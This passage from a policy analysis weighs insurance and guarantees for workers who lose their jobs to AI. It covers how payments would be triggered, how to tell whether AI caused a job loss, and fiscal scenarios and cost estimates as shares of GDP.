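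Governments could watch several measures at once. Anthropic suggests adding wages, the number of people working or looking for work, and labor's share of national income. Casar's bill uses an unemployment rate that also counts people who have given up looking. Each extra measure makes it harder for workers to predict whether the money will come. A simple rule that starts modest payments at a low threshold and increases them as unemployment rises would probably reassure people more than a precise rule they cannot follow.

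### Proving that AI took the job

AI displacement insurance and the insurance half of Marinescu's plan would pay people who lose their jobs to AI, so someone would have to decide which job losses AI caused. Suppose a call center that doesn't use AI loses its biggest customer to a rival that does, and lays off 20 people. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI, although their employer never used it. If the center had instead installed AI during a recession and laid off 20 people, even its managers might not know how many they would have kept without AI.

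Employers' own explanations are a poor guide to whether AI caused a layoff. Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) reports that employers mentioned AI in 54,694 of more than 1.1 million job cuts announced in 2025, or about 5 percent. A firm may blame AI to look modern, or not mention it to avoid bad publicity. If firms had to pay higher contributions for AI layoffs, they would have more reason not to mention it.

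Dynan and colleagues expect that limiting payments to workers displaced by AI would be hard to administer and would draw complaints of unfairness, since other workers will go on losing jobs to trade or older technologies. They suggest a compromise that pays workers when there are signs of lasting change, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job. Officials could check these signs more easily than whether AI caused the job loss.

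Limiting the guarantee to workers who lose their jobs because of AI also weakens it, because workers who fear AI would still have to save in case their claim failed or, as insured depositors feared in Gujarat, took too long. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by recommending stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. This broader support costs more in an ordinary recession, but workers can count on it.

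### What AI might do to the federal budget

Whether the government could afford such promises depends partly on how AI affects its budget. Dynan and colleagues started from the official projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years, and asked how AI might change it.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
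|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | – | – | – | 175 percent of GDP |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | All, in proportion | 136 percent |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 percent |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | About 126 percent |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 percent |

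Debt ends 49 points lower when capital wins than in the official projection, but Dynan and colleagues do not include the cost of any new support for people who lose their jobs. The lower debt therefore does not show that the government could easily afford to help them. In that scenario, the job losses also build up over 30 years, and other workers or machines are assumed to make up all of the lost work, so output does not slump.

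In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. But Congress has usually kept most other kinds of spending roughly steady as a share of GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that some of the savings may never happen.

The economy grows much faster when capital wins than when inequality rises, yet debt ends at the same level. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15 percent of the extra income when it all goes to capital, compared with 25.9 percent when it goes to the same rich households as a mix of pay and profits. If the extra income came as that mix, the faster growth would cut debt by 94 points, leaving it lower than today.

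Anthropic cites *Preserving Fiscal Stability in the Age of Transformative AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) for the general problem. Governments tax work more heavily than capital, so when income moves from workers to owners, the same tax laws collect a smaller share of the economy while the cost of supporting people rises. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers get 60 and pay 25 percent in tax, and owners get 40 and pay 15 percent, so the government collects 21. If AI raises output to 120 but workers get only 40 and owners get 80, the government collects 22, which is about 18 percent of output instead of 21 percent.

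Dynan and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing capital more, would discourage investment, and that much capital would move abroad unless other countries raised their taxes too. In a 2026 paper that they discuss, Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption, which owners of capital would pay when they spend their gains, and propose using such a tax to fund a basic income. Displaced workers would also pay this tax when they spent their benefits, unless the government exempted a basic amount.

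### The cost of replacing half of median pay

None of the plans gives a cost for a stated level of support at a stated level of unemployment, but a rough one is easy to work out. The American labor force is about 170 million people, and 4.0 percent of them were unemployed in November 2026. Official figures for 2025 put median full-time pay at roughly $1,200 a week and GDP at about $31 trillion. Half of median pay is then $31,200 a year. (Pay and GDP have both grown since, so the shares below should hardly change.)

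| | 10 percent unemployment | 25 percent unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people out of work | 10.2 million | 35.7 million |
| Cost of half of median pay for a year | $318 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| As a share of GDP | 1.0 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Payroll taxes lost, at about 15 percent of median pay | 0.3 percent of GDP | 1.1 percent of GDP |
| Total strain on the budget | 1.3 percent of GDP | 4.7 percent of GDP |

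Existing unemployment insurance would cover part of this cost for the first six months. The cost would be higher if AI mostly displaced well-paid workers whose benefits were based on their old wages, or if the government also paid people who had stopped looking for work.

The total as a share of GDP also depends on the size of the economy. At 25 percent unemployment, it would be 6.2 percent if output fell by a quarter, roughly as it did in the Great Depression, and 3.5 percent if AI raised output by 35 percent, as in the scenario where capital wins.

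The federal government could borrow 1.3 percent of GDP a year for several years without much trouble. It could probably also borrow 4.7 percent for a year or two, although that is about three-quarters of what Congress approves each year for defense and other annually funded programs. Borrowing that much for ten years would add about 47 percent of GDP to the debt before interest, nearly as much as the entire improvement in the debt in the scenario where capital wins. A lasting guarantee at that level would need new taxes.

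The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for the support that Dynan and colleagues leave out. If AI favors capital over labor, 6 percent fewer people work after 30 years, or about 10 million at today's employment level. If the government paid each of them half of median pay as the losses built up, and growth roughly offset the interest, debt would end about 13 points higher, using up about a quarter of the 49-point improvement. If the same 10 million lost their jobs within a year or two, the government would have to support all of them before the extra growth arrived.

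A universal payment would cost far more than a guarantee limited to people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, or about 16 percent of GDP, and the government would owe it even if everyone had a job. The limited guarantee costs little while unemployment stays low, but its cost in a panic matters too. If AI alone would push unemployment to 10 percent and panic would push it to 25 percent, a guarantee that prevented the panic would cost about 1 percent of GDP a year. People would believe it only if the government could raise 3.6 percent of GDP and also cover the taxes lost in the panic.
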